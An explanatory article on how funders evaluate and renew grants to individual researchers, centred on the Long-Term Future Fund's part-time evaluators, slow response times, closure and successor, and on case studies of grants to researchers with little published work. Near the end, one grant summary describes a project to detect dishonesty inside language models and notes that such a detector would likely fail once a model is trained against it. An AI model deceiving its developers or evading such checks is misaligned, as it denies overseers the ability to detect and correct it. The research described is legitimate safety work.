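# How funders evaluate and renew grants to individual researchers

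## What a grant to an individual researcher involves

An individual grant is money that a funder awards directly to a named person, for research or for living costs during research. Most public science money instead goes to a university, which employs the scientist and keeps the accounts. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, some researchers work outside universities and companies and live on individual grants, often lasting six to twelve months. Small charitable funds make many of these grants. Their evaluators, who assess applications and recommend or decide on funding, often have little published work to judge by.

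*Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022) defines a grant as an upfront payment for research output that nobody can fully specify in advance or write into a contract. A prize-giver pays only after success, a lender can ask for the money back, and a client who commissions research tells the researcher what to deliver. A grant funder can do none of this, so much depends on choosing well at the start and on what happens when the money runs out.

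### What the money covers

The largest item in the grant is usually the researcher's own pay. Other costs include travel, equipment and computing time for experiments. Wise (2022), in *Things for grant applicants to remember about living expenses*, warns applicants about costs that an employer would normally handle. Self-employed people pay both the employer's and the employee's share of payroll taxes. In a country without national health care, they also buy their own health insurance. Wise also suggests short-term disability insurance, noting that most policies cover pregnancy only if they began before the pregnancy.

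How a grant is taxed depends on the country and on what the grant is for. Many countries treat a grant as self-employment income if it is the recipient's main income, while a grant that pays only for project expenses often doesn't have to be declared, according to *Can I get tax advice from EV relating to my grant?* by EA Funds, a group of charitable funds in the effective altruism movement. EA Funds lets applicants include the cost of a tax adviser in their budget.

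How much to pay a grantee is a judgement call. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants from 2017 to 2026 to people working on AI risk and similar threats. In *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, its evaluators described a rule of thumb of offering new, unproven grantees roughly 70% of what they would earn in industry. One reader asked why the fund didn't match academic pay instead. Another reader answered that part of a professor's compensation is prestige and tenure, which a fund cannot provide.

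Other things that come with a job have no line in a grant budget. A manager notices when a project has stalled. Colleagues can tell the next funder that the work is good. An employment contract often continues until someone ends it, whereas a grant stops on its end date unless someone renews it. Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, counts going without much of this as an advantage for the right sort of person, who gets to set their own agenda. He was making about $90,000 a year at the time. He also tells newcomers to expect to write a lot about why they chose their problems and methods, because the field has no shared framework and funders cannot take the reasons for granted.

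### Projects, people and training

A project grant pays for a stated piece of work. The R01, the standard grant of the US National Institutes of Health, is a project grant. The evaluator can judge the plan beforehand and compare the results with it afterwards.

A grant to a person pays for their time and leaves the choice of work largely to them. Azoulay and Li suggest that a funder might prefer this because the promise of any line of research is hard to predict and can change, so money spent on one project may have less lasting value than money spent on people or equipment. But the evaluator then has to predict how well the researcher will choose problems.

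A training grant pays for a period of learning meant to lead to a career. One such programme is *Career development and transition funding*, run by Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its examples include an engineer who wants three months of study for a career in information security and a machine learning professor who wants a year's sabbatical to explore AI safety. One actual recipient, Bryce Cai, planned to work through introductory projects in technical AI safety, but dropped the plan when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship. He now works there full-time. Abandoning the plan would have made a project grant a failure, but this was a very good outcome for a training grant. The example comes from the funder's own website, however, and funders tend to publicise their successes.

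A single six-month alignment grant can fund a project, a researcher as a person, and their training all at once, so the evaluator and the grantee may have different ideas of what would count as success. The difference becomes apparent when the grantee asks for more money. If the grant was for a project that is now finished, the grantee needs a new plan. If it was for the researcher as a person, they still need to look promising. If it was for training, they may already have trained enough.

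### One application, from form to renewal

Lena, an invented applicant, has a new physics PhD and wants to spend six months working on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. She asks a small fund for $40,000, of which $34,000 is for living costs and tax, $4,000 for computing and $2,000 for travel.

The form takes her about a day, the same time Wentworth reports for his own applications. Coefficient Giving asks for little more than a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a short budget and a CV. Someone at Lena's fund then checks whether the application falls within the fund's purpose. This takes minutes, but nobody gets to it until day 5.

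Next the fund assigns Lena's application to an evaluator. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes a typical arrangement, in which one lead evaluator weighs the benefits, drawbacks and cost, writes an assessment and scores the application from -5 to +5. Lena's evaluator has another job, as evaluators often do, so her application sits unread until day 19. Evaluators at the Long-Term Future Fund generally spent three to ten hours a week on the work, according to its former chair in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023).

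The evaluator likes the application and writes to two referees, the slower of whom takes ten days to reply. The evaluator has a short call with Lena on day 32, and then colleagues read the assessment and add their own scores. At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, the average score has to exceed a threshold between 2.5 and 3. If Lena gets +4, +3 and +1, her average is 2.67, which passes if the threshold is 2.5 and fails if it is 3. This threshold is her fund's funding bar, the lowest estimated quality at which it will fund an application. The bar changes with the budget, so the same application can succeed one year and fail the next.

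Lena receives approval 42 days after submitting her application. This response time, measured from submission to decision, matches Coefficient Giving's six-week target.

Before Lena is paid, other reviewers check the grant against charity law, and she signs an agreement and sends her bank details. These checks hardly ever change the decision. Almost all approved applications pass them at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, and Open Philanthropy went on to make over 98% of the roughly 200 grants it had conditionally approved in 2016. The checks do take time, however. The Survival and Flourishing Fund typically pays charities within about 20 business days of approval, and due diligence can add one to three months. Lena receives her grant in one lump sum on day 72. The Foresight Institute also usually pays in a lump sum and keeps instalments for larger, multi-year projects, according to its *Guidelines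 and Policies* (2025).

Lena's 72 days are close to a real timetable. *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* set a deadline of 15 February, with answers promised by 31 March, 44 days later, and most of the money expected to be paid by 30 April, 30 days after that. Lena's evaluation took perhaps ten hours. The rest of the time was spent waiting for someone to open the file, for a referee, for colleagues' scores and for signatures.

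At the end of the six months, Lena writes a short report. If she wants a renewal, a new grant that lets her continue, it will take another 72 days from submission to payment. To avoid a gap, she has to apply around day 110 of her 182-day grant, so the evaluator will judge her on less than four months of work. If she waits to apply until the grant ends, she goes ten weeks without income unless someone offers bridge funding, money to cover the gap.

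Lena's fund has the same four problems as any other funder of individuals. It has few evaluator hours, answers slowly, has to judge unpublished or speculative work, and has to decide what to promise about renewal.

### What ten hours of evaluation cost

Ten hours spent assessing a $40,000 grant to an individual come to 15 minutes per $1,000 granted. The same ten hours spent on a $1 million grant to an organisation come to 36 seconds per $1,000, so the smaller grant takes 25 times as much assessment time per dollar.

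EA Funds started a fund in 2026 with about $1 million in seed money (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*). If a fund of that size gave everything away in grants like Lena's, it would make 25 grants and spend 250 hours on them. If it accepted one application in four and spent two hours on each one it rejected, the rejections would add 150 hours, for a total of 400, or ten full working weeks.

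Evaluators can spend less time on smaller grants, but only up to a point. Somebody still has to read the proposal, find out who the applicant is and do the legal checks, and none of these tasks gets much shorter when the grant is smaller.

*Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) presents a simple model of how a fixed cost of checking affects funding, with one applicant, based on work by Ben-Porath and colleagues. Let θ be what the funder gains by funding the applicant instead of keeping the money. The applicant knows θ and wants the grant regardless. The funder doesn't know θ but can find it out at a cost c. If funding unchecked applicants would lose value on average, the funder does best to check and fund those whose claimed θ is at least c, and to turn down everyone else without checking. Applicants with a θ between zero and c lose out, though the funder would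 support them if checking were free. Checking Lena costs about as much as checking a large organisation, but θ tends to grow with the size of the grant, so more of the applicants who lose out will be people like her.

How much this matters depends on what an evaluator's hour is worth. At $100 an hour, ten hours cost $1,000, which is 2.5% of Lena's grant and 0.1% of the large one. A fund could accept 2.5%, but the hours matter more if the evaluator would otherwise have spent them on other grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 hiring post from Coefficient Giving, estimated that a new evaluator there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Over 2,000 working hours, that is $15,000 an hour. At that rate, ten hours on Lena's application would delay $150,000 of other grants, nearly four times what she asked for.

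A commenter on the post, who had sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, disputed that evaluators are so scarce. The commenter pointed out that this fund hires people for a month or two and allocates millions of dollars on common-sense judgements, and named five organisations that could use more money right away. A member of Coefficient Giving's staff answered that some such groups want a wider range of donors, that some extra spending would fall below the funding bar, and that others were waiting for a renewal that nobody had time to investigate. The commenter has a point about well-known organisations, but it applies less to Lena, because evaluators need to have heard of an applicant to judge her by common sense.

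### Slow answers, thin evidence and renewal

Slow answers do the most harm when they are also unpredictable. With a lease to sign or a job offer about to expire, Lena can plan more easily around a definite six-week wait than around a four-week wait that may turn into twelve. Most applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund hear within a few weeks to a month, but the fund doesn't guarantee this. Coefficient Giving doesn't guarantee its six-week target either, though it lets applicants say that they need an earlier decision.

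As for thin evidence, Carnehl and colleagues distinguish two problems for a funder. Applicants know more than the funder about how good their ideas are (hidden information), and the funder cannot observe how they spend their time once they have the money (hidden action). An established scientist's list of papers helps with both, but Lena has only a thesis in another subject. Wentworth, summarising the view of a Long-Term Future Fund evaluator, lists three substitutes for a record: an application that shows a grasp of the problem (which is rare), a reference from someone the evaluators trust, or public writing. References favour applicants who already know someone the evaluators trust, while anyone who can afford to work unpaid can produce public writing. Wentworth took about a year to get his first grant, from leaving a data science job in late 2018 to late 2019, though he guesses that a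 few months would be enough for someone who knew their goal from the start.

Renewal is partly a way to deal with limited evidence. A funder can make a small first grant, see what comes of it, and stop if nothing does. Azoulay and Li call this staged funding and note that venture capital investors do the same.

The prospect of renewal also gives the researcher a reason to work. Carnehl and colleagues set out a model by Maurer and Scotchmer of when that reason is strong enough. Suppose a grant is worth v to the researcher, the effort of doing the work reduces that value by k, the researcher has a fundable idea in any later period with probability λ, and the researcher discounts the future at rate r. The funder renews only researchers who worked in every earlier period. A researcher who shirks therefore gets v once, while one who works gets v − k now and again whenever a new idea comes along,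 for a total of (v − k) + (λ/r)(v − k). Working is the better choice if λ is at least rk/(v − k). If v = 5, k = 4 and r = 0.1, the researcher has to expect a fundable idea in at least 40% of periods.

Suppose the funder is so short of money or staff that a researcher who has earned a renewal gets it only half the time. The prospect of renewal is then worth half as much, and the figure rises to 80%. An unreliable promise of renewal therefore weakens the incentive for all but the most confident researchers. The model also assumes that the funder can tell which researchers worked, which is a strong assumption when the work is speculative and four months old.

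Azoulay and Li warn that a firm rule tying renewal to visible output may lead researchers to squeeze papers out of weak projects or choose safer ones from the start. Biomedical evidence links longer, more forgiving grants with riskier research. A funder could promise several years at once, but it would then be committing money before it knew the next year's budget or applicants. As early as 1937, Alan Gregg, an officer of the Rockefeller Foundation, complained in a memorandum quoted by Azoulay and Li that short-term grants made "a mockery of long-term planning". The foundation's project grants at the time typically ran for three years.

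## The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026: part-time evaluators and slow answers

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million in total, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The average grant was a little over $42,000, close to what Lena asked for. The fund's evaluators also wrote openly about its delays, so outsiders can see fairly well what kept applicants waiting.

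### How an application moved through the fund

Until 2021 the fund worked in rounds. EA Funds' *Long-Term Future Fund and EA Meta Fund applications open* (2020) set a deadline of 12 June. Anyone who missed it had to wait about four months for the next evaluation, unless the request was urgent. Each round brought in about 50 applications. In a public question session, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) explained that five volunteers evaluated them. One was Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong.

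Asya Bergal became chair in February 2021 and replaced the rounds with rolling applications. She guesses that this brought in good projects that other funders never saw because they had fixed deadlines or supported a narrower range of work. In *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!* (2021), EA Funds said it aimed to evaluate most applications within 21 days and all of them within 42.

As at Lena's fund, each application had a lead evaluator, and colleagues voted on it. The chair assigned the applications and reviewed each result with some outside advisers before sending the decision. When the fund took applications in rounds, an application needed a score of 2.5. The Long-Term Future Fund's advertisement for a full-time chair in autumn 2023 described an imaginary working day. The chair spends an hour voting on applications and 40 minutes evaluating a research proposal whose lead evaluator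 is on holiday. The applicant had written three days earlier to say that the proposal was urgent.

Few people read each application. Bergal wrote in 2023 that by default one evaluator looked at it and the chair gave it a second look. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), one evaluator said that two or three people read each application, with more for large grants and close decisions, while another said that one evaluator handled the vast majority, with a quick check by the chair. Having one reader saves time, but nobody else is likely to catch that reader's mistakes. Bergal thought it also made the job worse, saying the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

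### The case for part-time evaluators

The fund was short of evaluator time, but it relied on part-timers partly on principle. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds for years and was leading the Long-Term Future Fund when it closed, set out the reasoning in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Full-time evaluators spend little time doing technical work or building organisations, so without many years of earlier experience, they rarely understand any area well enough to back a promising idea that most of the field overlooks or looks down on. Parikh also thinks they find it harder to change direction, because of their past commitments and because they have to seek out information that a researcher runs into every day. The fund therefore looked for evaluators who mostly did the kind of work it funded.

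Linchuan Zhang, another evaluator, similarly argued that the chair should be quite good at alignment research, though not necessarily among the best, so that mediocre scientists or non-technical people wouldn't end up setting the field's research agenda.

People who are good at alignment research usually want to do it rather than evaluate grants, and evaluators kept leaving to concentrate on their main jobs. Bergal wasn't convinced that people doing good work should also take on evaluating, and she admits that this made her bad at persuading them to join. Zhang attributes some of the fund's failings to Bergal's uncertainty about whether her hours there did more good than her hours at her main job, at Open Philanthropy. Zhang found her uncertainty puzzling, since the fifth hour of the week at a small fund ought to matter more than the fortieth at a large one.

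A former evaluator came to the opposite conclusion from Parikh and wanted the fund to hire people with more time and less expertise. In this evaluator's experience, part-timers had little time, training or supervision but a fair amount of power, and the money moved mainly within existing social circles.

Parikh's argument seems strongest for evaluating unusual research ideas, which depends mostly on judgement. It is much weaker for following up with a referee or telling an applicant that the decision will be late. These tasks need someone who is reliably available, so an expert with another job is a poor choice for them.

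### Four times the applications

The fund grew quickly under Bergal, as her figures show.

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Share of applications funded | 16% | 30% |
| Total granted | about $1.3 million | about $9.1 million |
| Average grant | about $38,000 | about $35,000 |

When its money grew sevenfold, the fund kept its grants the same size and made nearly eight times as many, so almost all the extra money went to additional grants that had to be evaluated. Making grants seven times as large instead would have required hardly any more evaluators.

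Habryka estimated in the September 2023 thread that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. At 2,000 hours per full-time position, that is 3,000 hours a year, or about three and a half hours for each of the 878 applications. If every successful application took ten hours, as Lena's did, evaluators would have had only 36 minutes for each one they rejected, though this calculation is crude.

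For comparison, Habryka guessed that the Open Philanthropy team funding similar community projects made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff. That is about a third as many grants per person. But Open Philanthropy's grants were much larger, so it had good reason to spend longer on each.

Adding part-timers helped less than one might expect, because the chair had to check new evaluators' work more closely. Bergal found that the time she spent on an application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its lead evaluator had been at the fund. Evaluators came and went, so many were new at any given time. One of the fund's evaluators had already said in 2020 that the main obstacle to a larger team was the effort of coordinating it.

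### Why the median hides the worst waits

From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund's median response time was 29 days, quicker than Lena's six weeks. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, though this covers a different period and Bergal warned that the mean was unstable. But Zhang gave similar figures in September 2023, about one month for the median and two for the mean. A mean that far above the median means some applicants waited a very long time.

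Suppose that 80 out of 100 applicants wait exactly 29 days. For the mean to reach 54 days, the other 20 have to wait 154 days on average, or about five months. An applicant who has heard nothing by day 30 must be one of the 20 and can expect to wait about another four months. Real waits would be more spread out, but whenever a small group waits far longer than everyone else, applicants who have already waited a long time should expect a longer remaining wait than new applicants.

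Long delays can do disproportionately more harm than short ones. An applicant with some savings can get through an extra two weeks, but after an extra three months they may have had to take a job or start a PhD, and the grant may be worth nothing to them. Bergal eventually changed the application form to warn that the fund might miss applicants' deadlines and to encourage anyone with an urgent request to apply elsewhere too.

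When the fund ran short of money in 2023 and raised its funding bar, it held on to applications that would have passed the old bar but not the new one. Zhang explained that evaluators were waiting for donations and trying to interest other funders. As a result, some of the people who waited longest were those with fairly strong applications, which could be held for months, while clearly weak ones could be rejected quickly.

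One applicant described waiting four months without replies to emails and called the experience "disrespectful". A reader named Ryan complained in the September 2023 thread that the website still promised an answer within eight weeks. Ryan said applicants could wait past eight weeks, send several emails and then wait weeks more just to find out what was going on. Zhang apologised and said he thought the fund had already corrected the website.

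Critics also asked EA Funds to publish its actual response times. A staff member posted figures for all its funds combined. The median was 15 days for people who had applied in the previous 30 days and 20 days for those who had applied in the previous 90. But nobody who applied in the previous 30 days could have waited longer than 30 days, so figures like these necessarily leave out slow cases. A critic suggested looking only at applications at least three months old, and reporting how many were still unanswered and how long the slowest 20% and 5% took. Those numbers would be far more useful than the median to an applicant deciding whether to sign a lease.

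The same staff member reported that applicants rated their satisfaction with the processing time at 4.58 out of 5. That is hard to reconcile with the complaints, though perhaps most applicants were happy and a few had a terrible time. The rating also depends on who filled in the feedback form, and the staff member didn't know what share of applicants had.

### What the evaluators blamed

Bergal mainly blamed the fund's structure, but accepted a fair share of the responsibility herself. The part-time evaluators had no manager in the usual sense, and she couldn't count on anyone, including herself, to work regular hours. They had been able to plan for one busy stretch in each round, but rolling applications each had their own deadline and required steady work all year. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, which removed one of the field's largest sources of money,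 then brought more applications and made each decision harder. At least one evaluator was also overwhelmingly busy dealing with the aftermath.

Habryka put more weight on workload. He thought the fund would have handled the basics very well if its workload hadn't grown about fivefold in one to two years. Ryan answered that a sudden rise could excuse a couple of bad months, but a fund should have adapted after eight months or more.

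Zhang largely agreed with the critics. Because money was short, he was prioritizing fundraising and public communication over answering applicants quickly. He also suspected that missing one deadline makes the next easier to ignore, both for a single evaluator and for the team. The fund already had automatic deadline reminders, so forgetfulness alone can't explain the missed deadlines.

Parikh agreed that the fund should be faster but denied that it was unusually slow. He had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview, another funder in the field. In the 16 months to April 2023, the fund had evaluated more than 1,000 applications and recommended about $13 million in grants, mostly with part-time evaluators. A commenter who had long raised money for charities guessed that a funder answering in two months was faster than 80% of foundations.

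Parikh may well be right about other funders, but applicants plan around the date their own funder gives them, and this fund kept missing dates it had chosen. Parikh and Zhang both accepted that the fund should set more accurate expectations.

Bergal's explanation fits the pattern better than volume alone does. Most applications moved at a reasonable pace, but some got stuck with a busy evaluator because nobody had time to get them moving again. A growing queue would have delayed everyone, yet the median response time was still 28 days in autumn 2023, with what the fund called a long tail of much slower replies. Other delays had more ordinary causes, such as a complicated legal question or a bug in the software that tracked applications.

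In 2023, the fund responded to this diagnosis by trying to hire a full-time chair. It offered between $120,000 and $240,000 a year and acknowledged that relying entirely on part-timers made it less reliable. In April 2026, Loïc Watine, the new director of EA Funds, was again looking for full-time leadership for the fund. He wrote that applicants had in some cases "waited too long for decisions".

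### A return to rounds, then a stop in payments

Bergal had suggested in 2023 that the fund go back to grant rounds if it couldn't find full-time staff. *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* introduced a trial of this, partly to give applicants predictable dates and partly to reconsider the funding bar by comparing applications side by side. Applicants in a hurry could use a fast track, but needed a substantially stronger application to succeed.

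The form also required every grant to end by 31 August 2025. The fund expected to pay most of the money by the end of April, so a researcher who waited for payment before starting could have had as little as four months to do the work. The fund later dropped the rule.

A merger caused the next disruption. EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, were both projects of Effective Ventures, a larger charity that was winding down. Parikh and two leaders of the centre announced in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that the two projects would leave as one organisation, with a target date of 1 July 2025. EA Funds made grants in many countries under complicated rules, but had only two full-time employees.

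No new grants would be processed from 1 June to 31 July 2025. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) explained that Effective Ventures needed the time to close its old payment systems, and that CEA needed it to make sure the new ones worked. EA Funds (2025) repeated the dates in a post on 5 May, four days before the cut-off for applications. Evaluators would keep working during the pause, but anyone who applied after 9 May would get no money until August at the earliest, a wait of at least 83 days for someone who applied on 10 May. The fund's response times would not include this delay, because they measure only the time to a decision.

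Applicants approved by 1 June could still be paid during the pause if they completed the legal checks by 10 June. One person who was approved on 31 May and sent in the documents on 2 June still had to ask in the comments whether the payment would come before August or after.

Once payments resumed, the Long-Term Future Fund gave tax-exempt US charities and registered UK charities priority over individuals. In a notice on its home page at the end of August 2025, EA Funds attributed this to "operational reasons" following the pause. It still accepted applications from individuals but asked them to allow extra time. Further down the page, it still advertised grants "usually granted within 21 days".

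A commenter in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 question session explained why a charity might treat the two groups differently. Under the rules on how a non-profit uses its money, it can give to another non-profit quite easily, but giving to an individual can be difficult or even impossible. Lena would have been at the back of the queue because she was applying as an individual, however good her application was.

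### Why the fund closed

Parikh announced the closure in August 2026. When the fund started in 2017, few other funders made grants in AI safety, but by 2026 several had large programmes for technical research, policy and career changes. Its evaluators also wanted to do other things. Habryka, for instance, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders share one pool of applications.

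The legal burden was also a problem for Parikh. Grants to individuals, companies and work close to politics took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism. These were often the grants that excited him most, and he noticed that he was adjusting what he would consider to fit what the centre could easily handle. He didn't think the centre was being unreasonable, but he no longer wanted to make that trade-off.

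Parikh also rejected the idea that a shortage of evaluator hours is the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thinks the field more often lacks people who notice important, underrated considerations and act on them decisively. This only partly conflicts with Coefficient Giving's hiring post, which put a high value on each new evaluator, because Parikh was writing about how to spend billions. He agreed in his own post that dedicated staff are a great help in getting through small grants like those his fund made. More evaluator hours may not produce better ideas about where the money should go, but they would have got many of his applicants an answer sooner.

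The fund had about $3.7 million left. Its evaluators kept control of roughly three-quarters, for existing applicants and for projects they found through Lightcone Commons. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, went to start a successor.

### A successor with full-time staff

EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund on the day it announced the closure, with Lowe Lundin as its full-time head. Lundin had previously run the AI grant programme at another foundation. The fund was hiring a second full-time evaluator, who would spend more than 80% of their time on grants. It accepts applications year-round, including from individuals, and typically grants between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*.

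The fund has a new name because Parikh regards the old fund's record as mostly a product of particular people's judgement, which a new team can't inherit. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, took the same view in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). It had recommended the Long-Term Future Fund after evaluating it, but decided it couldn't rely on that evaluation for the successor.

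Two full-time evaluators should be enough for the new fund at its present size. Suppose it received 878 applications a year, as many as the old one in its busiest reported year, and could afford only 25 grants of $40,000. At ten hours for each grant and two for each rejection, the work would take about 1,950 hours, or roughly one person's working year, so the fund would run out of money long before it ran out of evaluator time. But Lundin hopes to raise several times more, and doing so will take some of his time.

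Watine's main evidence for full-time leadership comes from another of EA Funds' four funds, the Animal Welfare Fund. It went from raising about $3 million a year to about $10 million in little more than a year under a full-time head. That is a good argument for full-time fundraising, but it doesn't show whether full-time staff answer individual researchers faster or spot unusual ideas as well as working researchers do.

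Watine expects part-time experts to remain useful to EA Funds, and Parikh is advising the new fund. Some of the old evaluators also continue to work part-time at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons.

Lundin declined to promise a response time until the fund could meet it, and warned that answers would be slower in the first few months. He promised quarterly reports with concrete figures, the first before the end of 2026, and asked people to judge the fund by those. The first report doesn't seem to have come out as of early December. Giving What We Can plans its own evaluation for early 2027, when the fund should have made enough grants to judge.

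## How the Long-Term Future Fund judged people with little published work

The Long-Term Future Fund's public grant reports explain what its evaluators relied on when an applicant had published little or nothing. The reports cover only successful applications, so they can't show how these applicants differed from those the fund rejected. They also became less detailed. In 2019 the fund explained nearly every grant, but the report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) discusses at length fewer than 20 of the 327 grants paid since January 2022, and 52 grantees had asked the fund not to report their grants publicly.

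### Evidence other than papers

The Long-Term Future Fund based some early grants mainly on conversations with the applicants. Its *April 2019* (2019) covers 21 grants, including $30,000 each to Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo for independent theoretical AI safety research. Alex Zhu, who evaluated the three, gave almost the same reason for each grant. He found the research direction promising, and he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with the person. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, would assess the results later. One of them had also recommended Girardo. Outsiders can't check whether the conversations were as good as Zhu thought.

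Applicants' earlier jobs gave evaluators firmer evidence, but it was often irrelevant. Srinivasan had managed six engineers for two years at a software company he and Zhu founded. This suggests that he could organise his own work, but it is weak evidence that he could carry out his project, which was to produce a new theory of what AI systems can represent.

Public writing is easier to check, because anyone can read it. In 2021 Alex Flint received $80,000 for independent research into optimisation, knowledge and agency. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) includes Oliver Habryka's view that Flint's work was among the best by any independent researcher. Habryka particularly valued Flint's online posts, which exposed the hidden assumptions in vaguely stated problems. Joar Skalse, an Oxford undergraduate, received $10,000 in 2019, largely because of one co-authored paper that Habryka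 ranked as perhaps the second most important piece of writing on alignment in the previous 12 months. Habryka admitted he didn't know exactly what Skalse had contributed to it.

References mattered most when the evaluator couldn't follow the work. Vanessa Kosoy, who develops a mathematical theory of learning for use in alignment, received $100,000 to cover half of her pay for two years. Habryka had engaged relatively little with the theory and had found nobody who could explain it to him simply. He relied on positive references and Kosoy's contributions to other online discussions, and warned that his predictions about the work deserved little trust.

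A small grant can also produce the missing evidence. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg received $13,500 for three months to find out whether she could write a novel about catastrophic risks, a project she expected to take about a year. Orpheus Lummis had already used one grant to run an AI safety event when the fund gave them $10,000 to study machine learning. Of the grants Habryka recommended in that round, he was least confident about this one. He checked it less thoroughly because it was the smallest and seemed unlikely to do harm.

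By 2023, evaluators could also use results from training programmes. Joseph Bloom received $50,000 to study the inner workings of a neural network trained on simple decision tasks. The evaluator, Thomas Larsen, liked Bloom's write-up of a first result, and a referee reported that Bloom had been among the top three participants in ARENA, a training programme for AI safety. Larsen still encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs, because he thinks people generally get more done in an organisation. But those jobs are competitive, and he thought funding independent research would be a good alternative if Bloom didn't get one.

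The fund also changed its evaluators. Zhu left in early 2020, and the fund's *Long Term Future Fund September 2020 grants* (2020) introduced two replacements, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal, who had backgrounds in AI safety and strategy. The fund had looked for people with these backgrounds so that it could evaluate applications in those areas more carefully.

### Backing people whose projects the evaluator doubted

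Alex Turner was in the third year of a computer science PhD in 2019 and supported himself by teaching. He asked the fund to pay for one or more terms so he could spend more time on alignment. He was working on impact measures, which are meant to limit how much an AI system changes its surroundings. With a good impact measure, a system built to make as many paperclips as possible would make only a few thousand.

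Habryka liked how Turner worked. Turner had reviewed many mathematics textbooks on LessWrong, asked readers what to study next, and started on open problems long before he had finished the usual background reading. He had come up with new ideas about impact measures quite quickly. But Habryka thought this line of research was very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems, and several researchers he had talked to agreed. He also worried that a grant would draw attention away from better approaches.

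Habryka deferred to other researchers whose judgement he trusted and who were excited about Turner's work. Without their endorsement, he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant, or at least not one as large as $30,000. He asked readers to take the recommendation as an endorsement of Turner's way of working, not of impact measures.

The fund later gave Turner two more grants of $30,000, one of $31,500 and, in 2023, one of $220,000 for a full year. Habryka still disagreed with the directions Turner chose, but considered these grants probably among the fund's best in recent years. Turner had found more of interest than Habryka expected in approaches Habryka thought would lead nowhere. Habryka considered it especially important to reward work that shows a funder was partly wrong. He was assessing his own decisions, and we can't infer from one good result how often such bets fail. But a fund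 that supported only directions its evaluators believed in would have rejected Turner at the start.

David Manheim's grant depended even more on the person. He asked for two to three months of funding to model how states and companies behave around risks from advanced AI. In the August 2019 grant report, posted on CEA's web forum, Habryka wrote that he wasn't excited about the project. He had low expectations of international relations research in general, though he acknowledged having read little of it.

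Habryka recommended $30,000 anyway because he trusted Manheim to choose good problems. Manheim had noticed a very brief post about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim for it, and had written a full paper on the subject with the post's author. He had a doctorate from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institution, and people he had mentored spoke well of him. He also explained his reasoning online, where others could criticise it. Habryka probably wouldn't have recommended the grant without this public record. He told Manheim to work on whatever he thought best, so Manheim was free to drop the plan.

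### Backing an idea before the results are in

Joe Collman received $35,000 in 2021, his third grant from the fund in less than two years. He worked on amplification, in which people use AI assistance to supervise systems too capable for them to check alone. He also studied debate, a related method in which AI systems argue against each other and a human judges which is right.

Gleave, who evaluated the application, credited Collman with finding a new problem in debate, but thought the method had more pressing ones. Collman had also argued that splitting a debater into separate agents and keeping certain information from one of them would lead to better results. Gleave thought this was promising but couldn't assess it fully because Collman hadn't yet written it up in detail. He interviewed Collman and concluded that the proposal had significant potential.

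His main hesitation was that Collman had produced little that others could read. He would usually expect a clear record of successful projects after several years of funding. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because the research was risky and might not produce results quickly, but he planned to give more weight to concrete output in any future renewal. The warning was fair, but it also gave Collman a reason to choose safer projects, which is the effect that worries Azoulay and Li.

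Larsen gave a more explicit assessment of an idea in 2023, when Kaarel Hänni and three colleagues received $167,480. They had started their project at SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, and wanted to extend a method for detecting dishonesty in AI systems. The method, by Colin Burns and colleagues, looks inside a language model for a pattern that tracks whether a statement is true. It uses the fact that a statement q and its negation must have probabilities that add up to 1:

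P(q) + P(not q) = 1.

The team proposed looking at two statements at once, which adds conditions the pattern must satisfy. For example, P(p and q) can't be greater than P(p).

Larsen asked whether the project would help with alignment if it succeeded, and how likely this team was to succeed. He was lukewarm on the first question because he expected the detector to fail once developers trained a model against it, so a company might discover its model was deceptive but be unable to use the detector to fix it. Still, he thought even a warning could help persuade a company to stop.

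On the second question, the team had begun to replicate the original result and had ideas that seemed reasonable to Larsen, though not amazing. None of them had an established research record. Strong references from Burns and from John Wentworth made Larsen much more enthusiastic. So references seem to have influenced him heavily, even though he assessed the idea in unusual detail. Still, his reasoning is easier to dispute because he split up the question. For example, someone who thinks a detector is useless unless developers can train against it should reject the project, however good the team is.

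### What a numerical estimate can capture

Evaluators rarely put numbers on the value of a grant. One guessed that they made explicit back-of-the-envelope calculations for 5 to 20% of grants, with each evaluator deciding when to make one. Evaluators often received many similar applications, so repeating the calculation every time might have added little.

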